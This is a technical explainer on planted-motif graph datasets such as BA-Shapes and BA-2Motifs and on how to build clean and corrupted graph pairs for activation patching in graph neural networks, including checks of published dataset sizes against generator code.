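# Planted-motif graphs as ground truth for clean and corrupted pairs

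## Background: planted motifs, graph neural networks and paired inputs

A planted-motif graph is a synthetic graph whose label has a known cause. To make one, a researcher generates a random graph or tree, called the base graph, attaches a small fixed pattern, called the motif, and assigns the label according to the motif. For example, a graph with a house-shaped motif might belong to class 0 and a graph with a ring to class 1. Researchers use such graphs to test methods for explaining graph neural networks (GNNs), a family of models that make predictions from graphs such as molecules or social networks. They know which part of a planted-motif graph determines its label, whereas they may not know for certain which atoms matter in a real molecule.

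The same knowledge should let researchers build matched pairs of inputs. Editing only the motif turns a clean graph into a corrupted one that, ideally, differs from it only in the cause of the label. Language-model researchers use such pairs to find which internal parts of a model carry a given piece of information. How well this works for GNNs depends on the graphs, the edit and what the trained model has learned.

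### Graphs, degrees and motifs

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges. Each edge connects two nodes, which are called neighbours. The degree of a node is the number of its neighbours. Each edge adds one to the degree of both nodes it connects, so the degrees sum to twice the number of edges. A subgraph consists of some of the nodes and some of the edges between them, and a motif is a small subgraph of a fixed shape.

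The house is a common motif. It is a square with a fifth node, the roof, connected to the two upper corners. It has six edges. The upper corners have degree 3 and the other three nodes have degree 2. A ring of five nodes has only five edges, and every node has degree 2. One more edge usually connects the motif to the base graph, which raises the degree of the attached motif node by one.

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues created several widely used datasets for *GNNExplainer* (2019) by planting houses, six-node cycles and three-by-three grids in graphs. In most of these datasets the nodes have no informative features, so the label has to come from the shape of the graph.

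### Message passing

A GNN keeps a vector for every node and updates all the vectors layer by layer. In the notation of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, layer $k$ computes for each node $v$

$$a_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}^{(k)}\left(h_v^{(k-1)},\, a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

$N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $h_v^{(0)}$ holds the node's input features. AGGREGATE merges the neighbours' vectors into one, and COMBINE merges the result with the node's own vector. Both can contain trained weights, which are the same at every node. AGGREGATE must also return the same output whatever order the neighbours come in, as sum, mean and maximum do.

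Three nodes in a row, a–b–c, can hold the single numbers 1, 2 and 5 in place of vectors. In this example, each layer adds the neighbours' values to each node's value, with no other weights.

| Node | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 8 = 11 |
| b | 2 | 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 | 8 + 3 + 7 = 18 |
| c | 5 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 7 + 8 = 15 |

After one layer, the value at a depends only on a and b. After two layers, it also depends on c, whose value of 5 reaches a through b. In general, after $k$ layers, a node's vector can depend on everything within $k$ steps of it.

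The choice of aggregation matters a lot when nodes have no features. Suppose all three nodes in the row start at 1. The mean of each node's neighbours is then 1, and it would still be 1 if an extra edge closed the row into a triangle. The sum changes from 1, 2 and 1 on the row to 2, 2 and 2 on the triangle. Xu and colleagues compared mean and sum aggregation on two sets of Reddit discussion graphs in which every node had the same feature. Networks that took the mean scored 50.0% on the two-class task and 20.0% on the five-class task, exactly chance, while their own sum-based network reached 92.4% and 57.5%.

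Summing can also lose information, because neighbours with values 1 and 3 give the same total as two neighbours with value 2. According to *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026), a sum keeps all the information provided that the network first encodes the neighbours' values suitably. No encoding can achieve this for the mean or the maximum, since both discard how many times a value occurs.

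The graph convolutional network (GCN), a popular design, is somewhere in between. Xu and colleagues group it with the mean, but *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) gives a version that divides each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, counting a loop from each node to itself. If all inputs are 1, the result is about 0.91 at the ends of the row and 1.15 in the middle, compared with 1 at every corner of the triangle. A GCN of this form can therefore pick up degrees even from featureless graphs.

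### Labels for nodes and labels for graphs

In node classification, every node has its own label, such as "roof of a house" or "not in a house", and the model predicts it from the node's final vector. Ying and colleagues point out that this prediction depends only on information from the neighbourhood that feeds into the node through the model's layers. An edit outside that neighbourhood cannot change the prediction.

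In graph classification, the whole graph has one label, so the model must pool the final node vectors into a single vector before it can predict. It typically sums or averages them, and an edit anywhere in the graph can then affect the output. If the three-node network above stopped after one layer, sum pooling would give 3 + 8 + 7 = 18 and mean pooling would give 6. Two separate copies of the same graph would double the sum but leave the mean unchanged, so sum pooling is sensitive to graph size in a way that mean pooling is not. However, mean pooling dilutes the motif, because five motif nodes contribute a fifth of the average in a graph of 25 nodes and only a twentieth in a graph of 100. Removing those nodes also changes the number the model divides by.

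### Activation patching

An activation is a value that a network computes on the way from input to output. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another, then measures how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean input and the experimenter stores its activations.
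2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted input and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted input again, but with a chosen activation overwritten by its stored clean value.

If the patched run brings back the clean answer, the chosen activation carried information that the corrupted run lacked.

The difference between the two inputs determines what information a patch can locate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the correct completion. The two sentences are otherwise identical, so a patch that restores "Mary" has located something that depends on which name is repeated. If the corrupted sentence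 had instead mentioned Alice, Bob and Charlie, the same patch might have restored the answer by carrying over the names themselves or the fact that one of them is repeated, and the experiment could not show which. Patching also cannot detect parts of the model that respond to what the two sentences share, such as the act of giving, because those parts do the same thing in both runs.

Activations can be copied in either direction. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, or noising, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates, and the same can happen with a motif. Suppose a GNN has one internal signal for the roof of a house and another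 for its walls, and the corrupted graph triggers neither. If the model needs both signals to predict "house", restoring the roof signal alone doesn't restore the prediction, but corrupting it in the clean run breaks the prediction. If either signal is enough, restoring the roof signal restores the prediction, but corrupting it in the clean run has no effect because the wall signal is still present. Patching in only one direction would therefore miss the roof signal in one of these two models.

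The method of corruption also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods: swapping key words for related ones, and adding random noise to the numerical representation of those words. A swap leaves an ordinary sentence of the same length. In tests of factual recall in the language model GPT-2 XL, noise produced peak effects two to five times as high as word swaps did. They suspect that part of this gap arises because noise pushes the model outside the range of inputs on which its internal mechanisms work normally. They recommend word swaps for this reason, though their evidence for it is tentative.

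### Why graphs are harder to pair than sentences

Words in two versions of a sentence can be matched by position, but the nodes of a graph have no inherent order. Their numbers in a data file are arbitrary labels, and shuffling them changes neither the graph nor the model's prediction. A GNN also applies the same neurons at every node, so each neuron has one activation per node. To patch one of these activations, the experimenter must know which node in the corrupted graph corresponds to which node in the clean one. Two independently generated graphs have no natural correspondence, but if one graph is an edited copy of the other, every node kept in the edit has a known counterpart.

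He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) adapted patching methods to GNNs in *MINAR*. They avoided the difficulty by keeping all nodes and edges and corrupting only the features. For a network trained to find shortest paths, they set every edge weight to zero and reversed the values that mark the starting node. They mention that one could alter the structure instead, especially for tasks that depend only on structure. Planted motifs without node features are such a task. They have no informative feature to change, so the edit has to add, delete or move edges or nodes.

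Such an edit changes the routes along which messages travel. Deleting the edge b–c from the three-node example and rerunning the two layers leaves a at 6 instead of 11, although a keeps its only edge. Patching then copies the clean layer-1 value of b, which was 8, into the corrupted run. Node a recovers completely, since 3 + 8 = 11. Node b reaches only 11 of its original 18, and c stays at 5 instead of 15 because no edge carries the restored value to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises the general concern that a clean value may not fit the corrupted context, and advises that clean and corrupted inputs differ in a controlled way. Changing a name in a language model's input leaves the connections between positions the same, but a GNN gets its connections from the graph, so editing only the graph changes both the input and part of the computation.

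### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Planted motifs seem to address much of this. Whoever plants the motif knows which nodes to edit, and a program can make the same edit to thousands of graphs without renumbering the base graph. The labelling rule also gives the correct label for each corrupted graph. If the edit replaces a house with a ring, the corrupted graph should look like an ordinary member of the other class, just as changing a name in a sentence leaves an ordinary sentence.

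The term "ground truth", however, covers three separate things in this literature:

- The **label rule** is the recipe by which the author assigned labels, for example "house means class 0".
- The **ground-truth mask** is the list of nodes and edges that belong to the planted motif.
- The **model's mechanism** is what the trained network in fact computes to reach its prediction.

The author knows the label rule and the mask by construction, but training produces the mechanism, which nobody knows until experiments on the trained model reveal it.

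The mask marks the planted motif, but benchmarks often treat it as a record of how the model makes its prediction. Ying and colleagues scored explanations by how highly they ranked the motif's edges, and reported that GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average. That score measures agreement with the mask, which reflects agreement with the model only if the model relies on the motif. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) explains why it might not. Several different rationales can lead to the correct label, and a trained GNN may have learned just one of them, or another rationale altogether. For instance, if all base graphs have the same number of edges, a network could tell houses (six edges) from rings (five edges) by counting edges, without representing either shape.

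*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a starker case in its review of earlier work by Faber and colleagues. A network can learn to detect one class's motif and predict the other class by default, using a bias term, which is a constant added to the score for every input. Suppose the network detects the ring and defaults to "house". Deleting the house from a clean graph then leaves the prediction at "house", because there is still no ring. The label rule and the mask are correct and the edit is as intended, but the pair contains no change in behaviour for patching to trace.

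High accuracy does not rule this out. He and colleagues trained one GNN both to compute shortest distances and to decide which nodes a starting node can reach. It scored 100% on reachability in a test set with graphs of up to 200 nodes, far larger than those in training, but inspecting its weights showed that it was just comparing the computed distance with a threshold. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), by Barez, Wu and colleagues, notes more generally that results on a finite test set do not establish which mechanism produced them.

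So when an explanation disagrees with the mask, either the explanation method or the assumption that the model uses the motif may be wrong. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, similarly notes that when explanations are compared with human rationales, a low score can come from either the model or the explainer, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Even examining a model's internals directly may not yield one definitive list of parts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits, meaning sets of internal connections that reproduce a behaviour, from five language models performing a copying task. The circuits' connections differed depending on how common the copied words were, but the circuits were largely interchangeable, and the tests found no reliable evidence that they computed different things.

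## Choosing a dataset: how the graphs are built and labelled

Short programs generate the most common planted-motif datasets, and some of these programs add a few random edges as noise after attaching the motifs. Ying and colleagues built four of these datasets for node classification: BA-Shapes, BA-Community, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid. In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) rebuilt those four and added BA-2Motifs for graph classification. The papers' descriptions do not always match the released code, and some differences affect how cleanly an experimenter can edit a motif.

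### How a Barabási–Albert graph grows

Three of the five datasets use a Barabási–Albert (BA) graph as the base. This is a random graph built one node at a time, in which each new node is more likely to connect to existing nodes with a high degree. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published the model in 1999. In NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, the user sets the number of nodes, $n$, and the number of edges that each new node adds, $m$.

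The code in LibreTexts' *Generating BA graphs* implements this preference by keeping a list in which every node appears once for each of its edges, and drawing the new node's neighbours from that list. If $m = 1$ and node 0 already has edges to nodes 1, 2 and 3, the list is 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 3. The next node therefore connects to node 0 with probability 3/6 and to each of the others with probability 1/6. Older nodes have more chances to collect edges, so they tend to end up with the highest degrees.

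The program starts with $m$ unconnected nodes, and the first new node connects to all of them. Every later node also adds $m$ edges, so a finished graph with $n$ nodes has $m(n-m)$ edges. With $n = 300$ and $m = 5$, that is 5 × 295 = 1,475 edges.

With $m = 1$, each new node attaches to the graph by a single edge, so no cycle can form and the graph is a tree. It therefore cannot contain a house or a ring by accident. A base with $m = 5$ contains many triangles and squares, and almost certainly some unplanted houses.

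### The five recipes

BA-Shapes is a single graph. The recipe has five steps:

1. Grow a BA graph of 300 nodes with $m = 5$.
2. Attach 80 houses, each by one edge to a different base node.
3. Add some random edges between any nodes as noise.
4. Give every node the same feature.
5. Label each node by its role: base, top of a house, middle of a house or bottom of a house.

If a house forms by chance in the base graph, its nodes keep the base label. Only nodes in planted houses get house labels, so a model that detected every house perfectly would mislabel the nodes in accidental ones.

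BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs, called communities, with random edges between them. It has eight classes, one for each role in each community. Each node has ten random features. The code draws the first two around −1 in one community and around +1 in the other, and the remaining eight around zero in both. A model needs the features to identify the community and the structure to identify the role.

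Tree-Cycles replaces the BA graph with a balanced binary tree, in which every node above the bottom level has two children. The motifs are six-node cycles, and each node's label indicates whether it belongs to one. Tree-Grid is built the same way, but its motifs are three-by-three grids, each with nine nodes and twelve edges. Neither dataset has informative features.

BA-2Motifs is a collection of small graphs, each with one motif on a BA base. Half the graphs have a house and belong to class 0, and the other half have a five-node ring and belong to class 1. The node features are constant.

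### Checking the recipes against the published sizes

Luo and colleagues list the size of each dataset, so readers can check the recipes against those sizes. The settings missing from the papers come from two pieces of code. One is a script by Thorben Funke and colleagues, adapted from Ying and colleagues' repository and mirrored on uithub. The other is the version in the Deep Graph Library (DGL), a software package for GNNs. The table below combines these settings with the recipes above, and assumes a 20-node base with $m = 1$ for BA-2Motifs.

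| Dataset | Nodes | Edges before noise | Noise edges | Total edges | Edges listed by Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 300 + 80 × 5 = 700 | 1,475 + 480 + 80 = 2,035 | 20 | 2,055 | 4,110 |
| BA-Community | 2 × 700 = 1,400 | 2 × 2,035 + 350 = 4,420 | 40 | 4,460 | 8,920 |
| Tree-Cycles | 511 + 60 × 6 = 871 | 510 + 360 + 60 = 930, plus about 30 | 9 | about 969 | 1,950 |
| Tree-Grid | 511 + 80 × 9 = 1,231 | 510 + 960 + 80 = 1,550 | 155 | 1,705 | 3,410 |
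| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 × 25 = 25,000 | 500 × 26 + 500 × 25 = 25,500 | 0 | 25,500 | 51,392 |

For BA-Shapes, BA-Community and Tree-Grid, the listed edge count is exactly twice the calculated total. GNN software usually stores an undirected edge as two directed ones so that messages can travel both ways, and the published counts evidently include both.

The match also shows how much noise BA-Shapes contains. Ying and colleagues write that they added 0.1N random edges. If N is the number of nodes, that means 70 added edges and a listed edge count of 4,210. The script instead adds 20 edges, 1% of the existing number, which gives the published count of 4,110. Tree-Grid matches its published count only with 10% noise, the default in DGL.

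BA-Community differs between implementations. The script on uithub specifies $m = 4$ for the two base graphs, but a later line uses 5 instead, which is consistent with the published size. DGL uses 4, so its BA-Community has 3,872 edges instead of 4,460.

Both papers give the wrong number of motifs for Tree-Cycles. A binary tree with eight levels below the root has 511 nodes, and 80 six-node cycles would bring the total to 991. The published total is 871, which matches 60 cycles, DGL's default. Neither description mentions that the code also adds a second edge between the tree and about half the cycles, chosen at random. The published edge count corresponds to 975 edges, which would fit if 36 of the 60 cycles received a second edge.

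For BA-2Motifs, Luo and colleagues give 800 graphs in the text and 1,000 in the table. The table matches the released data, which has 1,000 graphs according to both DGL and the *BA2MotifDataset* page of PyTorch Geometric, another widely used GNN library. The edge counts also disagree. A 20-node tree has 19 edges, so adding a motif and its attaching edge gives 26 edges with a house and 25 with a ring. Counting both directions, the average is 51.0, as PyTorch Geometric reports. Luo and colleagues' total works out at 51.4 per graph, or 196 more undirected edges across the dataset than the recipe produces. Noise edges could account for the difference, but Luo and colleagues don't mention any in their description of BA-2Motifs. Anyone using the dataset should count the edges in their downloaded file.

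### Where the motifs attach and where the noise lands

Both papers describe attaching motifs to randomly selected base nodes, but the code spaces them evenly. In BA-Shapes, it attaches a house to every third base node from 0 to 237, so the last 62 nodes added never receive one. Nodes added earlier to a BA graph tend to have more neighbours, so the houses sit on a better-connected part of the base than they would under random selection.

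The script always attaches a house by one of its upper corners, which raises that corner's degree from 3 to 4. The copy of the generator in GOOD, a benchmark for testing models on data unlike their training data, attaches the house by its roof instead. Two "house" datasets can therefore have different degrees at the same position in the motif.

Noise can also alter the motifs. In BA-Shapes, 400 of the 700 nodes belong to houses, so most of the 20 random edges touch at least one house. On average, they touch about 20 of the 80 houses. The problem is much worse in Tree-Grid, where 155 noise edges leave only about one grid in ten untouched. An experimenter who edits a grid must decide whether to keep the noise edges attached to its nodes, and the answer can differ from one grid to the next.

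Some cycles in Tree-Cycles have a second edge attaching them to the tree. If that edge joins a different point on the cycle to a different tree node, it closes a new loop that runs partly through the tree, but the tree nodes on that loop are still labelled "not in a cycle". Opening the planted cycle also leaves the new loop, or a larger one, in place. For clean pairs, it is safer to use only cycles with a single attaching edge, or to regenerate the dataset without the second edges.

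Two details of the files can cause silent errors. First, Luo and colleagues number the top, middle and bottom roles in a house 1, 2 and 3, but in the code the middle is 1, the bottom 2 and the top 3. Second, DGL stores each edge of the four node-classification datasets in one direction only. Both edges of a roof node point away from it, so unless the user adds the reverse edges, the roof receives no messages from the rest of its house. A patching experiment on such a graph would give misleading results for reasons unrelated to the model's mechanism.

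### Generating variants and reading the masks

A researcher can generate new graphs with PyTorch Geometric's ExplainerDataset class instead of downloading a fixed file. The user chooses a base graph (BA, Erdős–Rényi, grid or tree), a motif (house, cycle, grid or a custom shape), the number of motifs per graph and the number of graphs. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, every possible edge appears independently with the same probability. A custom motif can be any small graph, so a researcher can design two motifs with the same number of edges.

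According to PyTorch Geometric's source code for *explainer_dataset*, the program picks a random base node and a random motif node for each attachment and joins them with one edge. It adds no noise edges and no node features. It also produces two masks:

- The **node mask** is 1 for every motif node and 0 for every base node.
- The **edge mask** is 1 for every edge inside a motif and 0 for all other edges, including the attaching edge.

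The attaching edge is thus outside the ground truth, and the two masks remove different things. Deleting the five nodes marked 1 in a house graph also deletes the attaching edge, leaving only the base. Deleting the edges marked 1 leaves all five nodes in the graph, one connected to the base by the attaching edge and the other four isolated. A model that sums its node vectors will produce different outputs for these two graphs, even though both are "the graph without its motif".

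The library's suggested recipe for new BA-2Motifs graphs needs some changes. It sets the base to 25 nodes, so each graph has 30 nodes instead of the 25 in the original. It also labels nodes rather than graphs, so the user has to add a label for each graph.

The base graph can be disconnected if it is built with PyTorch Geometric's own BA function, which Debian's *random.py* reproduces. That function adds the new node to the list before drawing its neighbour, so a node can be drawn as its own neighbour. With $m = 1$, this happens to node $i$ (counting from 0) with probability $1/(2i+1)$. The function later discards the self-loop, so the node starts a separate piece of the graph. For 25 nodes, these probabilities add up to about 1.6, so the average base has 2.6 pieces. Only about 18% of bases are connected. If the motif attaches to a small piece, no message can travel between it and most of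 the graph. The number of base edges also varies. Building the base in NetworkX avoids both problems.

The library also has an older, deprecated class for BA-Shapes. The copy in Debian's *ba_shapes.py* omits the noise edges and, like the newer class, leaves the attaching edge unmarked. By default, it selects 60 nodes to explain, each the upper corner that joins one of the last 60 houses to the base. Results on these nodes describe the most exposed position in a house and may not hold for the roof or the floor.

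### Labels that depend on more than one motif

In the five original datasets, each class has at most one kind of motif. Later designs relax this. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, consider tasks in which any of several motifs is enough for a positive label:

$$Y = \max\{E_1, E_2, \ldots, E_s\}$$

Here $E_i$ is 1 if the graph's author planted motif $i$ and 0 otherwise. In their molecular example, mutagenicity, a molecule is positive if it contains the chemical group NO₂ or NH₂. They also note that a motif may appear by chance in the rest of the graph, as houses can in BA-Shapes.

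Their synthetic dataset of this kind, BA-4Motif, has two motifs per label, which allows a useful control. Swapping a motif for the other one with the same label should leave the prediction unchanged, while swapping it for a motif of the other class should change the prediction. A model that reacts equally to both swaps is probably responding to the edit itself. A graph containing two motifs with the same label would pose a different problem, because removing one would leave the label unchanged.

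In BAMultiShapes, a graph's label depends on which combination of three motifs it contains. The motifs are a house, a grid and a wheel, which is a ring with a central node joined to every other node. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two of the three. PyTorch Geometric includes the dataset in *torch_geometric.datasets* and credits it to the paper *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*.

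| Motifs in the graph | Label | Label after removing one motif |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Not applicable |
| One | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 1 | 0 |
| Three | 0 | 1 |

In BAMultiShapes, the same edit can turn the label on, turn it off or leave it unchanged, depending on what else the graph contains. No single motif causes the label, and a mask that marks all planted motifs doesn't show the labelling rule. But the dataset can be used to test whether a model has a separate signal for each shape and where it combines them.

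BA-Neg is designed so that a graph can belong to a class because it lacks a motif. The mask for such a graph has nothing to mark. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025) meet the same problem in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, which explains GNNs with logical rules about which patterns are present or absent. They can trace a pattern's presence to particular edges in a graph, but they can illustrate its absence only with a typical example of the missing pattern. To make a clean and corrupted pair, the experimenter has to add the motif to the graph that lacks it. The added nodes have no counterparts in the clean run, so the experimenter cannot patch their activations in the usual way.

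### More varied graphs and real molecules

Agarwal and colleagues raise another objection, that trivial methods such as choosing a random node or edge can recover the ground truth in some older benchmarks. The masks in small graphs do cover a large share of the graph. In a BA-2Motifs graph with a house, 6 of the 26 edges belong to the motif, so a random edge is correct 23% of the time.

ShapeGGen is an alternative generator that joins many small subgraphs, each containing a motif, into one large graph. It labels each node by the number of motifs within a set number of steps. The user can vary the graph's size, its degree distribution and how often neighbours share a label. Nodes have both informative and uninformative features, and ShapeGGen supplies ground-truth masks for both the features and the structure.

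Labelling each node by the number of motifs near it gives finer control over the edit. Removing one of two motifs near a node should move the node to the one-motif class, and the other motif remains for comparison. But several nodes may be near the same motif, so one edit can change many labels. An experimenter who patches a single node has to check which other nodes changed class.

B-XAIC, a benchmark from 2025, uses real molecules instead of random graphs. Its labels follow explicit rules about chemical structure, such as whether a molecule contains a certain element or ring system. The label rule is as certain as in a synthetic dataset, and the graphs look like those chemists care about. However, the rest of the molecule is not random. Molecules with a given ring system may also tend to be larger or to contain particular atoms, and a model can learn those associations. Spurious-Motif and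 GOOD-Motif deliberately build such associations into synthetic graphs. Real molecules are also harder to edit, because atoms form limited numbers of bonds and an arbitrary change can produce an impossible molecule.

### Which dataset suits which edit

BA-2Motifs is the easiest dataset to start with. Both classes have a motif, so an experimenter can swap one for the other. A house is a five-node ring with one extra edge between its upper corners. Deleting that edge turns a class 0 graph into a class 1 graph and keeps every node, which makes patching simple. The drawback is that the two graphs have different numbers of edges. A researcher who writes a new generator can also create the graphs in pairs by attaching each motif to a copy of the same base at the same node.

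The four node-classification datasets are less convenient. The node whose prediction is being studied usually belongs to the motif, so deleting the motif's nodes would delete it too. The experimenter has to rearrange or remove edges instead. BA-Shapes also has no second motif to swap in, so if a ring replaces a house, the label rule has no class for the ring's nodes. The 80 houses are also not independent examples. When two of them attach to neighbouring base nodes, the upper corners that join them to the base are only three steps apart. That is within reach of the three-layer networks that Luo and colleagues trained, so editing one house can change a prediction in the other.

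Unlike the other datasets, BA-Community lets an experimenter swap the features of the two communities without changing any edges, so messages travel the same routes in the clean and corrupted runs. The swap corrupts the community information but leaves the house motif intact. This makes it a good first test of a patching program before trying structural edits.

| Dataset | Task | Node features | Does every class have a motif? | Suitable edits |
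|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | Node | Constant | No, base nodes have none | Rewire a house or remove its edges |
| BA-Community | Node | Informative about community | No | As BA-Shapes, or exchange features |
| Tree-Cycles | Node | Constant | No | Open a cycle that has one attaching edge |
| Tree-Grid | Node | Constant | No | Rewire a grid, after checking for noise edges |
| BA-2Motifs | Graph | Constant | Yes | Swap house and ring; removal leaves a graph with no defined label |
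| BA-4Motif | Graph | Uninformative | Yes, two per label | Swap across labels, or within a label as a control |
| BAMultiShapes | Graph | Constant | No, class 0 includes bare base graphs | Add or remove one motif from a known combination |
| BA-Neg | Graph | Uninformative | No, absence can be the evidence | Add the missing motif |
| ShapeGGen | Node | Informative and uninformative | Depends on the number of nearby motifs | Remove one nearby motif, or change features |
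| B-XAIC | Graph | Atom types and other chemistry | No, some labels mean that a structure is absent | Replace atoms or groups, keeping the molecule valid |

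## Making the corrupted graph: removing, rewiring or swapping the motif

An experimenter can corrupt a BA-2Motifs graph by removing the house motif, swapping it for a ring, or rewiring its edges into some other shape. These methods differ in what else they change and in whether the dataset's label rule covers the resulting graph.

Researchers rarely have this choice with real data. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual problem in causal inference, where each unit of study receives only one treatment, so researchers observe only the outcome of that treatment. With a synthetic graph, researchers can build both versions on the same base.

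Experimenters should use the label rule, not the model's response, to choose the edit that makes the corrupted graph. Work on explaining GNNs often uses the model's response instead. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj et al., 2022) reports that this literature defines a counterfactual as an altered input for which the model gives a different prediction. If an experimenter picks an edit because it flips the prediction, the flip is no longer evidence about the motif.

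### A worked graph

The example below follows the BA-2Motifs recipe. Its base is a tree with nodes 0 to 19 and these 19 edges:

0–1, 0–2, 0–3, 1–4, 0–5, 1–6, 2–7, 0–8, 3–9, 1–10, 4–11, 0–12, 5–13, 2–14, 1–15, 7–16, 0–17, 4–18, 6–19

The house has a roof r, two shoulders s1 and s2 (the upper corners), and two bottom corners b1 and b2, with b1 below s1 and b2 below s2. A separate edge connects the roof to base node 4. None of the edits in the table below change the 19 base edges.

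| Graph | Edges that touch the five motif nodes | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph, with a house | 4–r, r–s1, r–s2, s1–s2, s1–b1, s2–b2, b1–b2 | 25 | 26 |
| Removal by deleting the nodes | None | 20 | 19 |
| Removal by deleting the motif's edges | 4–r | 25 | 20 |
| Swap for a ring | 4–r, r–s1, r–s2, s1–b1, s2–b2, b1–b2 | 25 | 25 |
| Rewiring | 4–r, r–s1, r–s2, s1–b1, s2–b2, s1–b2, s2–b1 | 25 | 26 |

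Reproducing this in code requires the node numbers. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.datasets.motif_generator.house* numbers the shoulders 0 and 1, the bottom corners 2 and 3, and the roof 4. When the house's nodes are numbered after those of a 20-node base, s1 is 20, s2 is 21, b2 is 22, b1 is 23 and r is 24. The file stores each edge in both directions, so deleting s1–s2 means deleting both 20→21 and 21→20.

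The class numbers also need checking. Luo and colleagues label the house motif 0 and the ring motif 1, but *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) reverses these labels for the same dataset.

### Removing the motif

Deleting the five motif nodes leaves only the base tree, which is a fifth smaller than the clean graph and has no counterparts for the deleted nodes.

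Deleting only the six edges inside the house keeps all 25 nodes but breaks the graph into five pieces, because s1, s2, b1 and b2 lose all their neighbours.

A toy network shows why these details matter. Every node starts at 1, and a single layer adds the neighbours' values to each node's own value. Each node then holds one plus its degree, so sum pooling gives the number of nodes plus twice the number of edges. The clean graph scores 25 + 52 = 77, and the same graph with a ring in place of the house scores 75. A classifier that predicts "house" above 76 and "ring" below it separates the two. Deleting the house's nodes gives 58 and deleting only its edges gives 65, so the classifier predicts "ring" for both, although neither graph contains a ring.

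An experimenter seeing that change might conclude that the model had detected the missing house, when it had only counted nodes and edges. A network that detects rings and predicts "house" by default would give the opposite answer for the same two graphs. Neither prediction is right or wrong, because every BA-2Motifs graph has either a house or a ring and the label rule assigns no class to a bare tree.

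Removal works better where one class has no motif. In MUTAG, a dataset of mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, Luo and colleagues find no explicit motif for the non-mutagenic class, so removing a mutagenic molecule's only NH₂ or NO₂ group should change its label. Removing every motif from a BAMultiShapes graph also leaves a graph with a defined label, because class 0 in Debian's *ba_multi_shapes.py* includes the bare base graph.

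Another option is to add a class for damaged motifs. Villia and colleagues deleted one random edge from the motif in a third of their BA-2Motifs graphs and gave those graphs a third label. Their three-layer GCN reached 82% accuracy on this version, compared with 98% on the original. However, deleting s1–s2, one of the six edges in a house, leaves a ring. If every edge is equally likely to be deleted, one in six damaged houses is identical to an intact ring. That affects only about 3% of the dataset, so it can't explain most of the drop in accuracy, but an experimenter who wants unambiguous labels should exclude those graphs.

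A class with no motif avoids the overlap. PyTorch Geometric's ExplainerDataset raises an error if the user asks for zero motifs, so the user has to generate the bare graphs separately. These graphs should have 25 nodes, or size alone will reveal the class. The matching edit then deletes s1–s2 and b1–b2, which leaves the roof with two short arms, s1–b1 and s2–b2. The result is a tree of 25 nodes, like the rest of its class. It has 24 edges instead of 26, and this loss is unavoidable because a tree always has one edge fewer than it has nodes.

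### Swapping the house for a ring

In the worked graph, the house differs from a ring only by the edge s1–s2. Deleting this edge leaves the ring r–s1–b1–b2–s2–r attached to node 4, and the correct label becomes "ring".

The reverse edit can be made in more ways. A five-node ring has five pairs of nodes without an edge between them, and joining any of these pairs makes a house. The choice determines which part of the house touches the base. In the worked graph, one of the five edges makes r the roof, two make it a shoulder and two make it a bottom corner. If the houses in the training graphs are all attached by a particular node, the experimenter should choose an edge that attaches this house the same way.

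Villia and colleagues give an example of the reverse edit from their own tool, which searches for changes that alter a model's prediction. The tool added one edge to a ring on nodes 20 to 24, which completed a house and changed the predicted class. Other swaps require more edits. Their BA-3Motifs dataset adds a class whose motif is a clique, in which all five nodes connect to one another, and turning a ring into that clique takes five new edges.

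The swap also exposes a weakness in the ground-truth mask, which marks all six edges of the house even though five of them are also in the ring. Only s1–s2 distinguishes this clean graph from its corrupted copy. An explanation that ranked s1–s2 first and ignored the other five would identify the difference exactly, but it would recover only one of the six edges in the mask. Similarly, patching can't find a part of the model that responds equally to both motifs, such as one that detects any loop.

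The main drawback is still the lost edge. Both shoulders drop from degree 3 to degree 2, so a model could separate the classes by average degree alone, which is 2.08 for houses and 2.00 for rings.

Generating the ring separately, even on the same base, can number its nodes differently from the house's. If the ring is numbered 0–1–2–3–4–0 and the house uses PyTorch Geometric's numbering, only the house has edges 0–3 and 1–4, and only the ring has 3–4. The graphs then differ by three edges instead of one. Copying the house graph and deleting s1–s2 avoids this.

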